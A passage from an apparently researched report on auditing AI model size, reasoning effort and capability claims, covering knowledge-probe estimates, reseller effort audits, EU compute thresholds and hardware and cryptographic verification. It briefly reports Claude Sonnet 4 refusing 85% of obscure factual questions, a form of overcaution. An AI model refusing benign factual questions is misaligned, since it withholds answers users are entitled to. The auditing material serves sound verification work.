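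The first problem was in that version's scoring, which subtracted a point for every wrong answer. According to the paper, a model's score on a tier could fall below zero, but the code replaced negative scores with zero. This mostly helped small models, which often guess wrongly on hard questions. Raising their scores flattens the line, which gives larger estimates for models at the top. The second problem was that roughly one question in ten was ambiguous or had a wrong reference answer, often because several researchers shared a name.

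Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. The two readers took the sharp drop as evidence that the method depends too heavily on arbitrary choices, and they didn't regard the new figure as the true size.

Li's later version no longer penalises wrong answers, so it no longer matters how negative scores are treated. It also drops 89 faulty questions and presents its results as ranges.

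| Analysis | Wrong answers | Questions | GPT-5.5 estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | penalised, tier scores never below zero | 1,400 | 9.7 trillion | 3.2 to 29 trillion |
| Re-analysis | penalised, tier scores can be negative | 1,269 | 1.5 trillion | 0.3 to 8.3 trillion |
| Later version | not penalised | 1,311 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15 trillion |

Li reports that different penalties barely change how well the line fits the open models but shift individual estimates by a factor of two or three, so the fit can't settle which scoring rule is right. Only two of the calibration sizes are around a trillion parameters or more, so any estimate for a model as large as GPT-5.5 is an extrapolation. The estimates are more useful for distinguishing a 30-billion-parameter model from a trillion-parameter one. For Claude Opus 4.7, Li's line gives about 0.7 trillion parameters,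 while the price curve discussed earlier gave 46 trillion.

### Memorised classics

In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) tests how well a model has memorised 37 famous texts, including *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution, rather than whether it knows obscure facts. Almost every developer trains on these texts, so differences in training data should matter less.

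The test gives the model a fragment of 4 to 24 words and asks for the next word. It uses 100 fragments of each length from each text and asks about each fragment in five different ways. Four recent and little-known texts show how well the model predicts words that it hasn't memorised. In all, the test takes 123,000 requests per model. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, then reduces the 444 resulting measurements to the single number *z* that best separates the models from one another. Across 19 open dense models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

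parameters in billions = 41.2 × *e*^(0.617*z*)

and it explained 95% of the variation. When Nikolić left out each model in turn, every prediction was within a factor of two of the true size. He therefore uses half the estimate as a lower bound. A second bound comes from pairwise comparisons: if a model remembers the texts significantly better than a known dense model, it is probably larger. The final bound is the higher of the two.

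Nikolić tested the bounds on 16 mixtures of experts with public sizes. None of the bounds exceeded the model's true total size, but they ranged from 11% to 86% of it. With only 16 tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 17% at 95% confidence. When the pairwise comparisons indicated that one dense model was larger than another, they were wrong about one time in eleven.

| Closed model | Nikolić's lower bound | Li's estimate (90% interval) |
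|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion | 1.6 trillion (0.5 to 5.1 trillion) |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 billion | 1.1 trillion (0.3 to 3.4 trillion) |
| GPT-4o | 111 billion | about 390 billion (120 billion to 1.2 trillion) |

The last estimate applies Li's line to the published score of 65.4%. The two methods are consistent here only because the bounds are low and the intervals are wide. For GPT-4o, both are also consistent with Erdil's estimate of 200 billion parameters, based on speed and price.

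### Why padding can't raise these estimates

Both methods estimate size from answers alone. By the proof above, the padded Llama 3.1 8B gets the same scores as the original, apart from chance variation, and therefore the same estimate. Llama 3.1 8B is one of Nikolić's 19 dense models, so the prediction for it was between 4 and 16 billion parameters. The prediction would stay in that range even if an engineer padded the model to a trillion parameters.

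The estimate would not refute a claim of 15 billion parameters. It would cast serious doubt on a claim that the model is an ordinary dense one with 70 billion, since every dense model of that size in the test received an estimate of at least 35 billion. But it wouldn't disprove the parameter count, because the file would contain 70 billion parameters. The estimate measures how much the model has memorised, which identity layers don't increase.

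A model's speed on known hardware sets an upper limit on the number of parameters it uses per token, while extensive knowledge suggests a lower limit on its total parameters. If a provider adds layers that do nothing, neither speed nor knowledge can show that the model is as large as the provider says.

### Refusals, retrieval and training data

Refusals make a model look smaller, because a question it declines to answer counts as a fact it doesn't know. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% on Li's questions, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. In the fifth tier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the questions and Sonnet 4 refused 85%. Taken literally, the lower score would mean Sonnet 4 was about 22 times smaller. Refusals probably also explain why Li's estimates fall from 1.3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 to 236 billion for Opus 4.8.

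This problem affects Nikolić's method less, because few models refuse to continue *Alice in Wonderland*. His lower bound rises from 35 billion parameters for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 49 billion for Haiku 4.5, while the estimate in the first version of Li's paper falls by more than half between the same two models.

Reasoning before answering can make a model look larger than it is. It raised the score of DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose size is public, by 17.3 percentage points. On Li's line, that corresponds to a 12-fold increase in size, although the weights were the same. The average gain over 30 models was only 2.3 points. Nikolić requires reasoning to be turned off.

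Retrieval would also inflate the estimates, because a service that looked up facts in a database or on the web could answer obscure questions without storing the answers in the model's weights. Li considers this unlikely for the models tested, because none answered more than about 28% of the questions in the hardest tier. That is reasonable evidence that the services weren't using a good search engine, but they could still have used a smaller database of moderately obscure facts.

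Training data affects both methods. Whether a model remembers a fact depends on how often the fact appeared in its training text, as well as on the model's capacity to store it. Li found that models knew the founding years of academic journals better than the journals' general prominence would predict, and the founding years of towns much worse. A developer who trained on more text about obscure institutions would therefore get a model that looked larger. Nikolić excludes models specialised in areas such as programming, because extensive fine-tuning can erase their memory of literature.

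Some of the errors for open models were large. Li's line put Nvidia's Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion parameters, seven times its actual size, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout at about 18 billion instead of 109 billion.

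## What size and computing say about capability

Buyers usually care about a model's size because they expect a larger model to be better. That expectation is reasonable when one team trains several models in the same way, but less reliable when the models come from different companies or years.

### Why larger models usually score better

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, trained six small models with the same design on the same collection of text. The smallest had 5 million parameters and the largest 828 million. The results fit the formula

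*L* = *a* × *N*^(−*α*) + *b* × *D*^(−*β*)

where *L* is the loss (here, how badly the model predicts correct answers to benchmark questions), *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The other four symbols are constants. Adding parameters lowers the first term by less and less, and it doesn't change the second term, which depends on the training data.

A model's benchmark score rises along an S-shaped curve as its loss falls. A model with a high loss guesses at random, so a small drop in loss doesn't show up in its score. In the middle of the curve, the same drop can raise the score a lot, and near the top it again makes little difference. Xiao and colleagues fitted this curve to models with fewer than 4 billion parameters and used it to predict the scores of two models with tens of billions.

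Memory for facts also improves steadily with size. Li cites a study of the BLOOM family of open models in which size explained 98% of the variation in accuracy on rare facts.

The formula assumes that training has set all *N* parameters, so anyone who put in the padded Llama's 15.0 billion would overestimate how good the model is.

### Why the link weakens across families and years

Li compared the sizes of open models from many developers with their scores on common benchmarks. The last column of the table shows the estimated monthly rise in scores among models of the same size.

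| Benchmark | Models | Variation explained by size | Monthly gain at the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 52% | 1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 25 | 69% | 0.82 points |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 30 | 71% | 0.58 points |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 90% | 0.03 points |
| Li's questions about obscure facts | 93 | 91% | 0.09 points |

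On GPQA Diamond, the scores of models of a given size rose by about 24 points in a year. Except for Li's own test, the scores come from the developers, who don't all use the same procedure and mostly publish results for larger models. But the differences between the benchmarks are too large for this to explain them fully.

### The densing law

Xiao and colleagues summarise such gains in one number, capability density:

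density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens would need to get the same score. Density is that count divided by the model's actual parameter count, so a 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

The first version of the study covered 29 open models and five benchmarks of general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. Llama 1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while Google's Gemma 2 9B and the Chinese model MiniCPM-3-4B, both from 2024, reached about 3. The highest density available doubled roughly every 3.3 months, a trend Xiao and colleagues call the densing law. The published version covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to *Sun Maosong's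 team proposes "Densing Law"* from Tsinghua University.

At that rate, density grows almost 11-fold in a year, and a model with 6.5 billion parameters could match the best 70-billion-parameter model of the year before. Xiao and colleagues attribute the increase largely to more and better training data. Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

The exact rate is uncertain for several reasons. The law describes the densest model at each date, not a typical one. The largest reference model had 828 million parameters, so Gemma 2 9B's effective size of about 27 billion is an extrapolation by a factor of more than 30. Some developers train on material that resembles the benchmarks, which raises density without a matching gain in ability. The team that proposed the law also develops MiniCPM, one of the densest models in the team's data, and trained the reference models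 on MiniCPM's training text.

Padding lowers density by definition. The padded Llama has the same effective size as the original but 1.87 times the parameters, so its density is 46.5% lower. By the densing law, that equals a little over three months of lost progress. Low density doesn't prove that a model contains padding, since an older or poorly trained model would also have low density.

### Facts take up space

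The densing law doesn't seem to apply to obscure facts. Li tested this with 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, using the equation

score = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × log₁₀(*N*) + *β*₂ × months since January 2024

The estimate of *β*₁ was 0.149, so doubling a model's size added about 4.5 percentage points to its score. If every 3.5 months of progress were worth a doubling in size, scores at a fixed size would have risen by 1.29 points a month. They rose by 0.13 points a month (95% interval −0.04 to 0.33), which is consistent with no progress.

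Benjamin and Lawrence, who found the scoring problems in Li's first version, also checked this result in *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. They repeated the analysis with adjustments for developer and model family, and with and without the disputed scoring rule. The monthly change always stayed within 0.4 points of zero. They object only to Li's claim to have falsified the densing law. They point out that the law was never meant to cover the recall of rare facts, although they also call the original densing study "very suspect".

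Li's explanation is that better training can reduce the storage a reasoning method needs, whereas an unpredictable fact always needs the same amount. Size is therefore a better guide to how many obscure facts a model can recall than to how well it solves mathematics problems.

### Paying for reasoning

Customers can often choose how much hidden reasoning a model writes by setting an effort level such as low, high or max. The weights are the same at every level. Customers pay for the hidden tokens too, so, leaving out the prompt,

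cost per answer = output tokens × price per output token.

At the standard prices given earlier, five cents buys 2,500 tokens from Claude Opus 5.5 or 1,250 from GPT-6.2 Astra. An expensive answer may come from an expensive model or from a cheap one that reasoned for a long time.

*Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, November 2026) compared effort levels on puzzles that a program can mark. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved all of its puzzles at the higher effort level and none at the lower one, so a tester who didn't record the setting could report either 100% or 0% for the same weights. Other models hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave equally good answers at both levels in 29 of 30 cases, and GPT-6 Astra solved even the hardest puzzle of each type at low effort.

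Their data also let us compare models' scores and costs. Each cost below is for a pair of answers, one at each effort level, calculated by dividing the cost of a whole audit by its number of pairs. One task is Nim, a game in which players take stones from heaps, and the model has to find a winning first move. The other is to find the remainder when a large power is divided by another number.

| Model | Puzzle | Score, higher effort | Score, low effort or no reasoning | Cost per pair |
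|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent Hy4 Flash | Nim | 86% | 0% | 0.01 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Nim | 100% | 46% | 0.05 cents |
| Tencent Hy4 | Nim | 100% | 0% | 0.19 cents |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Remainders | 89% | 56% | 1.3 cents |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Remainders | 95% | 67% | 2.4 cents |

Within each company, the more expensive model scored higher. This did not hold between companies. Hy4 cost about 3.5 times as much per pair as Claude Haiku 5.5, but it scored no better at higher effort and much worse without reasoning. The puzzles are narrow, and the models could rank differently on other work.

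### Auditing the effort that customers pay for

A customer who pays for high effort through a reseller can't easily tell whether the reseller passed that setting on, because the reseller can alter the token count in the reply and delay the answer to make it look as if the model reasoned for longer. IRIS, the substitution test described earlier, doesn't cover effort, on the grounds that changing it brings no profit when customers pay per token. Zhang and colleagues reply that some resellers charge a flat fee and save money when the model reasons less, while others add a markup to every token and earn more when the model reasons more than the customer requested.

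The SWAP test compares the service with itself. The auditor sends the same new puzzle twice, once at the paid effort level and once at a lower one, and tosses a coin to decide which goes first. If the reseller secretly treats both requests alike, each answer is equally likely to be the better one.

The auditor keeps score like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets a fraction *f* of it on the paid answer in every round. A win multiplies the money by 1 + *f*, a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*, and a tie leaves it unchanged. After *s* wins and *t* losses, the evidence is the average of

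(1 + *f*)^*s* × (1 − *f*)^*t*

over all values of *f* from 0 to 1. The auditor certifies the service once this average reaches 20. In a fair game, the chance of ever multiplying one's money by 20 is at most 1 in 20, so a reseller that treats both requests alike has at most a 5% chance of passing, however long the test runs. Six wins in a row give 18.1 and seven give 31.9, so an audit needs at least seven pairs. (The study lists a few certifications after six pairs, which its own formula wouldn't allow.)

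Zhang and colleagues tried SWAP on 27 models from 11 companies. It worked for 20 of them, and each audit cost between $0.001 and $3.70. For six others, the answers at the two effort levels were similar in quality. For Claude Fable 5.2, the only puzzle that showed a difference was so demanding that an audit would have cost more than $10.

The researchers built their own reseller to test SWAP. It certified all the honest services, 3.7% of those that secretly lowered the effort, and none of those that also added a delay. With Gemini 3 Flash, an honest answer took 34.1 seconds, a downgraded one 7.6 seconds, and a downgraded and delayed one 31.6 seconds, so response time alone would have exposed only the downgrade without the added delay.

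They then ran 89 audits at seven commercial resellers. Twenty failed, and only one reseller passed every audit. They classified nine failures as downgrades and eleven as upgrades, in which the reseller ran low-effort requests at a higher effort level. At one reseller, for example, Claude Haiku 5.5 solved 97% of the puzzles with reasoning supposedly turned off, compared with 46% through an honest service. One reseller that upgraded requests charged about five times as much for a low-effort request as another that followed the setting.

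The clearest cases are convincing, but some of the classifications are fragile. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 90% and 70% at the two effort levels through one reseller, and 90% and 72% through another. The study classifies the first as a downgrade and the second as an upgrade, because the second's average score just reached the dividing line. The models' own performance also varied, even through an honest service. The gap between Gemini 3 Flash's two scores there ranged from 7 to 26 percentage points on four dates within five weeks.

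A "certified" result shows only that the paid request got better treatment than the cheaper one. The researchers acknowledge that a reseller could lower "max" to a middle level and still pass if the gap stayed large enough. A reseller could also pass by sending every request to a different model and forwarding the effort setting, since SWAP never compares the answers with those of the claimed model.

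### Counting tokens and counting layers

An auditor can count billed tokens or layers without learning whether they were useful. Some earlier auditing methods try to count hidden tokens accurately, but even an accurate count measures only how much the model wrote. A model can check the same step repeatedly or continue until it reaches its output limit.

In the reseller audits, some answers were both slower and worse. GPT-6.1 Terra normally took 14.4 seconds at the effort level the customer had paid for and solved 89% of the problems. Through one reseller, it took 22.7 seconds and solved 53%. The extra time could have come from unhelpful reasoning, a queue or a deliberate delay, and the customer could not tell which.

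Useless tokens are harder to spot than identity layers, because even a pointless sentence may slightly change what the model writes next. The practical test is whether answers improve when the model writes more.

### Computing thresholds in the EU's AI Act

Lawmakers also use computing as a sign of capability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (European Commission, *Article 51*). Its provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission has been able to restrict access to a model or fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million since August 2026.

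A copy of the Act that artificialintelligenceact.eu published after the EU's July 2026 amendment still gives the threshold as 10²⁵. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would soon exceed it, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite requests from experts and governments.

The Commission can also use the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act to place a model that falls below the threshold in the same category. In the Act's original version, the first criterion is the number of parameters, and others include the training data, benchmark results and number of users. Padding increases the parameter count, so a company that pads a model to impress investors could also attract a regulator's attention.

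The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to estimate training computation. For some large dense transformers, providers can use

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *P* is the total number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The 6 consists of two operations per parameter to process a token and about four to work out how to adjust the weights.

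### What padding does to the estimate

Llama 3.1 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × 8.03 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ operations,

or 7% of the threshold. If an engineer adds 32 identity layers after training, the formula gives

6 × 15.01 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 1.35 × 10²⁴ operations.

The actual training computation is still 7.2 × 10²³, because no training tokens passed through the new layers. With 473 identity layers, the formula would give an estimate above 10²⁵.

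The Act's threshold applies to the computation that training actually used, so padding a finished model doesn't change its legal position. The formula is only one way to estimate that figure, and the guidelines allow an error of up to 30% of the reported value. With 32 identity layers the error is 46.5%, which exceeds that limit, but with 15 it would be 29%, so a provider could report the inflated number.

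The guidelines also describe a second method, which padding doesn't affect:

*C* = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × average utilisation

An auditor with the training records can calculate the training compute from the number of parameters and again from the chips used. If the first result is much higher, some of the parameters may have taken no part in training. There are also more innocent explanations, such as the model being a mixture of experts.

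Another threshold applies to companies that modify someone else's model. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, they normally take on a provider's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. For Llama 3.1 8B, that is about 2.4 × 10²³ operations. Padding requires no training, so an engineer could nearly double the model's size without coming close to the threshold.

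### Why a threshold doesn't measure ability

In the guidelines, the European Commission calls training computation an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Its practical advantage over a benchmark score is that a company can estimate it before the model exists, because the company plans its computing budget in advance.

The Act therefore treats exceeding the threshold as a reason to examine a model more closely. The provider can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, but must supply the evidence itself, such as benchmark results.

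A lower threshold, 10²³ training operations, helps to decide which models count as general-purpose, but the guidelines give exceptions. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations doesn't count if it can only transcribe speech, and one trained with fewer than 10²³ can count if it is unusually versatile.

A smaller model can also take more computation to train than a larger one. One of the Commission's reference models has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10²² operations to train, which is below the lower threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10²³ operations, which is above the threshold, because it trained on 11 times as many tokens.

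The total computation used to train a model doesn't include some sources of its ability. In distillation, a small model learns from the output of a larger one, and the provider need not count the computation that trained the larger model. Reasoning at the time of use doesn't count as training, so a customer can make a model much better at a task by raising the effort level without changing its official training figure.

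The capability developers get from a given amount of computation also changes over time. The densing law doesn't show by how much, because it is about parameters, and developers achieved part of the gain by training smaller models on more data, which takes more computation.

### What a capability audit has to test

To check a claim about a model's ability, the auditor should test that ability on the service that customers use. They should write new problems and mix them with ordinary requests, so that the provider can't easily recognise the test. Each claimed ability needs its own problems, since recall of obscure facts is weak evidence of programming ability.

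The number of problems depends on the difference that matters. To tell a model that solves 52% of a set of mathematics problems from one that solves 29%, as the Llama 3.1 and Llama 3 versions did on MATH, an auditor needs about 70 problems per model. Telling 95% from 89% takes about 320. (Both figures assume a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.)

The auditor also has to fix the effort level, the output limit and access to tools such as web search within each test, and test every effort level that the provider sells. The auditor should report tokens used and cost per task with the score, because a buyer may prefer a score of 89% at half the price. The test should also be repeated on several dates, because results can vary even through an honest service. In the SWAP study, Gemini 3 Flash's low-effort accuracy through such a service varied between 71% and 87%.

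Automatic marking works best for problems with one correct answer, and the strongest models now solve many of these at any effort level. Zhang and colleagues expect larger differences in writing, analysis and the design of solutions, but they consider how to mark such work objectively an unsolved problem. For these tasks an auditor would need human judges who don't know which model wrote each answer.

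An auditor can confirm the provider's claim about mathematics by testing the padded Llama on MATH, without deciding whether the model has 8 or 15 billion parameters.

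## What access to weights, hardware and proofs can establish

An auditor needs more than the model's answers and response times to decide whether the padded Llama has 8 or 15 billion useful parameters. Cai and colleagues sort audit methods by the access they require. Some need only the model's output text, some need token probabilities or control over the settings, and others depend on evidence from the provider, which could be the weights, signed reports or readings from its hardware, or a cryptographic proof.

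Besides the served model's identity, such evidence can help to answer three separate questions:

- Correct computation: did this answer come from running the claimed model on this prompt?
- Amount of computation: how much arithmetic did the server perform?
- Useful size: how many of the parameters contribute to the answer?

### Fixing the file with a hash

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short number, which is 256 bits long in the common SHA-256 standard. Changing one parameter out of 15 billion changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A provider that publishes the hash of its weights before an audit therefore can't hand over a different file later without the auditor noticing.

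For an open model, the auditor can compare the provider's hash with the hash of the developer's file. If they match, the files are identical. A mismatch doesn't establish that the two models give different answers, because saving the same weights in another format also changes the hash. The padded Llama likewise has a different hash from the original, although it gives the same answers.

An auditor who has the file can also count the parameters from the dimensions of the matrices. The count gives the nominal size, but neither the hash nor the count shows that the server uses this file.

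### Bypassing layers

An auditor with the weights can test directly whether a layer does anything. The auditor runs the model on a set of prompts, then runs it again with the hidden vector passed around layer *i*, and calculates

*D*ᵢ = the largest value of |*z* − *z*₋ᵢ|

where *z* is a token's score in the full model and *z*₋ᵢ its score without the layer. The maximum covers every prompt and all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary.

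In the padded Llama, *D*ᵢ is zero for each of the 32 added layers. It is also zero when the auditor removes all 32 together, which leaves the original model. With a 1,000-token prompt, testing all 64 layers by bypassing each in turn takes less than two seconds of arithmetic on one H100.

Testing trained layers one at a time isn't enough, because two of them may do similar work and each may seem expendable while the other is present. Identity layers don't have this complication, because the auditor can remove any combination of them without changing the output.

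A layer that makes no difference on the test prompts may still matter for a language or task that the auditor left out. An auditor with the weights can rule this out by checking whether the layer's two final matrices contain only zeros. If they do, the layer is idle on every possible input, as proved earlier. In the padded Llama, those matrices hold 2.4 billion zeros, or 16% of the file, so a program could find them just by counting zeros.

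If the identity layers use cancelling pairs of neurons instead, rounding may leave a tiny difference between the outputs of the padded and original models. The auditor then needs a tolerance, which could be set to the difference in outputs between two runs of the original model on different GPUs.

### Why no practical list of checks proves that a model is minimal

Each check detects one kind of waste, such as layers that return their input or neurons that duplicate each other. If a check finds waste, the auditor can remove it, which shows that a smaller model computes the same function. But a model that passes every check may still contain a kind of waste that nobody thought to look for.

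To certify that a model is as small as possible, the auditor would have to rule out every smaller network. The number of candidates is finite because a computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits, but a network with 7 billion 16-bit parameters has 2^112,000,000,000 possible combinations of parameter values. The auditor would have to compare each one with the original on every possible prompt. As explained earlier, no known shortcut works for all networks.

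Inspecting the weights therefore gives only an upper limit on useful size (8.0 billion parameters for the padded Llama). This limit falls whenever somebody finds more parameters to remove.

### Connecting the file to the service

An auditor who has the weights can recompute some of the answers that customers received and check whether the results match. Requiring an exact match is too strict, because harmless numerical noise often changes the result when the same model runs twice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the generated tokens with a trusted reference's predictions while allowing for this noise. Like any comparison of outputs, this can support a claim about the model's identity, but it can't tell the padded model from the original.

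The provider could also give the auditor fake traffic records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes placing devices on every data cable between a data centre and the outside world to hash everything that passes. The auditor can later pick a hash and demand the data that produced it, which goes to a separate facility that checks compliance without exposing the data. The scheme doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. It is meant to expose undisclosed workloads, but an auditor could also use the records to choose real requests to recompute.

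### What trusted hardware reports

The provider may not want to give anyone its weights. Encryption alone doesn't protect them during the computation, which needs full access to the inputs, weights and outputs, as Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains. A trusted execution environment protects them by isolating part of a machine so that not even the machine's owner can read or change what runs there.

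The hardware can also show which software it is running. When a program starts, the chip calculates the program's hash and signs it with a key that the manufacturer controls. The auditor checks the signature on this report, called an attestation, and compares the hash with that of a program they have already reviewed.

If the reviewed program loads weights with a known hash and runs every layer, attestation can establish which model the server ran, that it computed the output correctly, and how much computation it did. For the padded Llama, if the program runs the added layers, attestation would show that the server ran 64 layers with 15.0 billion parameters. If the program skips them, the auditor would see that in the code. Attestation does not establish the model's useful size, which the auditor can estimate only by testing the layers.

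That test could also run inside the isolated environment, so the auditor would see the result but never the weights. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells confidential computing, describes a similar arrangement in which an auditor's software reads a model's internal values as the model runs. According to Tinfoil, reading the values slows the model by a few percentage points at most. Most of the slowdown from confidential computing came from running GPU operations one by one instead of as a prepared sequence. Tinfoil considers the speed good enough even without special optimisation, though it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

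Attesting a program at start-up doesn't by itself show that the program produced a particular answer. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026), which deals with much smaller machines, lists four ways a result can be invalid. Somebody may have forged it without running the program, produced it on a different device, used a different model, or stopped the program before it finished. All four also apply to a hosted language model. For example, a server might attest to the right model and then forward the request to another machine, unless the customer's encrypted connection ends inside the attested environment.

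Recording which code a GPU executes during a computation slows the computation considerably. On small image models, the most detailed mode of *WarpGuard* (2026) slowed the work by a factor of 15.5 to 120. Recording only which functions ran slowed it by a factor of 1.9 to 6.9. The slowdown may differ for language models, but even a factor of 1.9 would nearly double the time needed to generate each token.

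Another approach is to run most of the computation on an ordinary GPU and check it in a small trusted environment. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) does this for attention. Moving data between the GPU and the trusted environment can be slow, especially with long prompts, so the method leaves most of the attention data on the GPU and divides the stored keys and values between them.

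All these methods rely on the chip's isolation and the manufacturer's keys. Someone who stole a signing key could forge reports, and the auditor could not detect the forgery from the report alone. Cai and colleagues think trusted hardware needs much less computation than cryptographic proofs, but point out that it depends on specific infrastructure and on providers agreeing to use it.

### Counting operations on the GPU

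GPUs have performance counters, which record events such as arithmetic operations and bytes read from memory. The counts depend on the dimensions of the model's matrices, so they provide information about the model's size without revealing its weights.

*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses the counters to check a provider's claim about a model's minimum or maximum size. The accompanying software, sept-usc's *Wave*, rejects the claim if it finds a model that would violate it and still fit the readings. The researchers tested minimum-size claims on GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models with three types of Nvidia GPU, including the H100. They set each claimed minimum at 75% or 125% of the true size. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a claim of "at least 6 billion" should pass and "at least 10 billion" should fail.

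These tests don't show how small a discrepancy the method can detect, but the discrepancy in the padding example is large. If a provider claimed at least 15 billion parameters but ran the plain 8-billion-parameter Llama, the claim would be 87% too high. WAVE should therefore catch a provider that skips the padding layers, but it should accept one that runs them, because the server then performs all the operations of a 15-billion-parameter model. Both predictions are based on how the method works, since the published experiments used ordinary models rather than padded ones.

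*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that WAVE was 87% to 93% accurate at telling families of inference workloads apart, which is a different task from checking a size claim. WAVE read 24 counters for each GPU operation using a debugging tool that was not meant for continuous use, and this added 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time. At that rate, the padded Llama would take 110 to 460 milliseconds per token instead of 8.6. An auditor could accept this delay for a few sampled requests, but the provider would know that an audit was taking place.

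Rahman and Tajdari use nine readings that Nvidia's GPUs supply with almost no overhead, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. A classifier using these readings distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, but its accuracy was as low as 43% on some of the hardest disguised workloads. The classifier could help a regulator check whether a company has reported all its training, but its output doesn't reveal how many parameters a model has.

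A provider that controls the machine's software could report false readings. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume hardware that prevents the operator from disabling, altering or fabricating them. *ShadowScope* (2025) compares counter readings with those from a trusted run of the same program, which also requires genuine readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) tries to avoid this assumption by giving the GPU tasks whose timing and memory behaviour change when it is busy. The results indicate how heavily the GPU is being used, but an auditor needs far more information to verify a model's size.

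### Proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof can establish correct computation without trusted hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short value that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. It then returns each answer with a proof of the following statement:

there are weights *W* that match the commitment, and running the declared architecture with *W* on prompt *x* gives answer *y*.

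A common form of commitment is the root of a Merkle tree. The provider hashes every parameter, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. To reveal one parameter later, the provider sends it with one hash from each level of the tree. For the 8.03 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 8B, that means 33 hashes, or about one kilobyte. *NanoZK* (2026) uses such a root as the model's public identity and checks it in the proof for every layer, so a provider can't prove one layer with the announced weights and another with different ones.

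The commitment identifies the claimed model only if someone has checked that it was computed from that model's weights. For an open model, anyone can do this by calculating the commitment from the developer's published weights. For a closed model, an auditor has to see the weights first. Otherwise, customers learn only that the provider keeps using the same unknown model.

Full proofs are slow to produce because they add cryptographic work to every step of the calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) put the usual overhead at a factor of 1,000 or more and cite a system that needs around 15 minutes to prove one inference by a 13-billion-parameter model. In that time, such a model could generate up to 116,000 tokens for a single user on one H100.

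Anchuri and colleagues check only a small random part of the calculation instead:

1. The server runs the model and commits to every intermediate value with a Merkle tree.
2. The client picks a random value in the output. The server reveals it, along with all the values in the previous layer that feed into it.
3. The client takes the corresponding weights from the committed model and checks that they produce the revealed output value.
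4. The client picks one of the values from the previous layer at random and repeats the check, and so on back to the input.

The client accepts the answer if every check on this path succeeds. Checking isolated values would be simpler, but a check in an early layer would often miss a disagreement between two models, because the inconsistencies usually appear only in the later layers. A complete path also ends at the input, which the server can't alter.

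Checking a single output of the feed-forward part of Llama 3.1 8B involves 14,336 intermediate values and as many weights. That is still a tiny fraction of the model, and producing the proof takes milliseconds instead of minutes, although the proof is somewhat larger.

Anchuri and colleagues tested the idea on an image classifier, ResNet-18, and on Llama 2 7B. In their tests, the check always distinguished between models with very different behaviour. They also tried several ways of constructing false intermediate values, and the check detected them all. These experimental results don't provide the mathematical guarantee of a full proof. The security argument also covers only substitutes that behave very differently from the claimed model, so a quantised version might pass.

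Repeated checks can expose a substitute that a single check would probably miss. If checking one path had only a 10% chance of exposing a certain substitute, 44 independent checks would have a 99% chance. Fines can also make rare checks enough to deter cheating. Suppose cheating saves a provider 0.1 cents per answer, and the client checks one answer in a thousand with the same 10% chance of detection. A fine of more than $10 would then make cheating unprofitable on average.

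The lightweight method reveals some of the model's weights and intermediate values to the client. Anchuri and colleagues also describe an alternative for when two servers run the same model and at least one is honest. If the servers' answers differ, the client repeatedly narrows down where their calculations first disagree, then checks that step. Halving a list of 7.5 billion multiplications until one remains takes 33 rounds.

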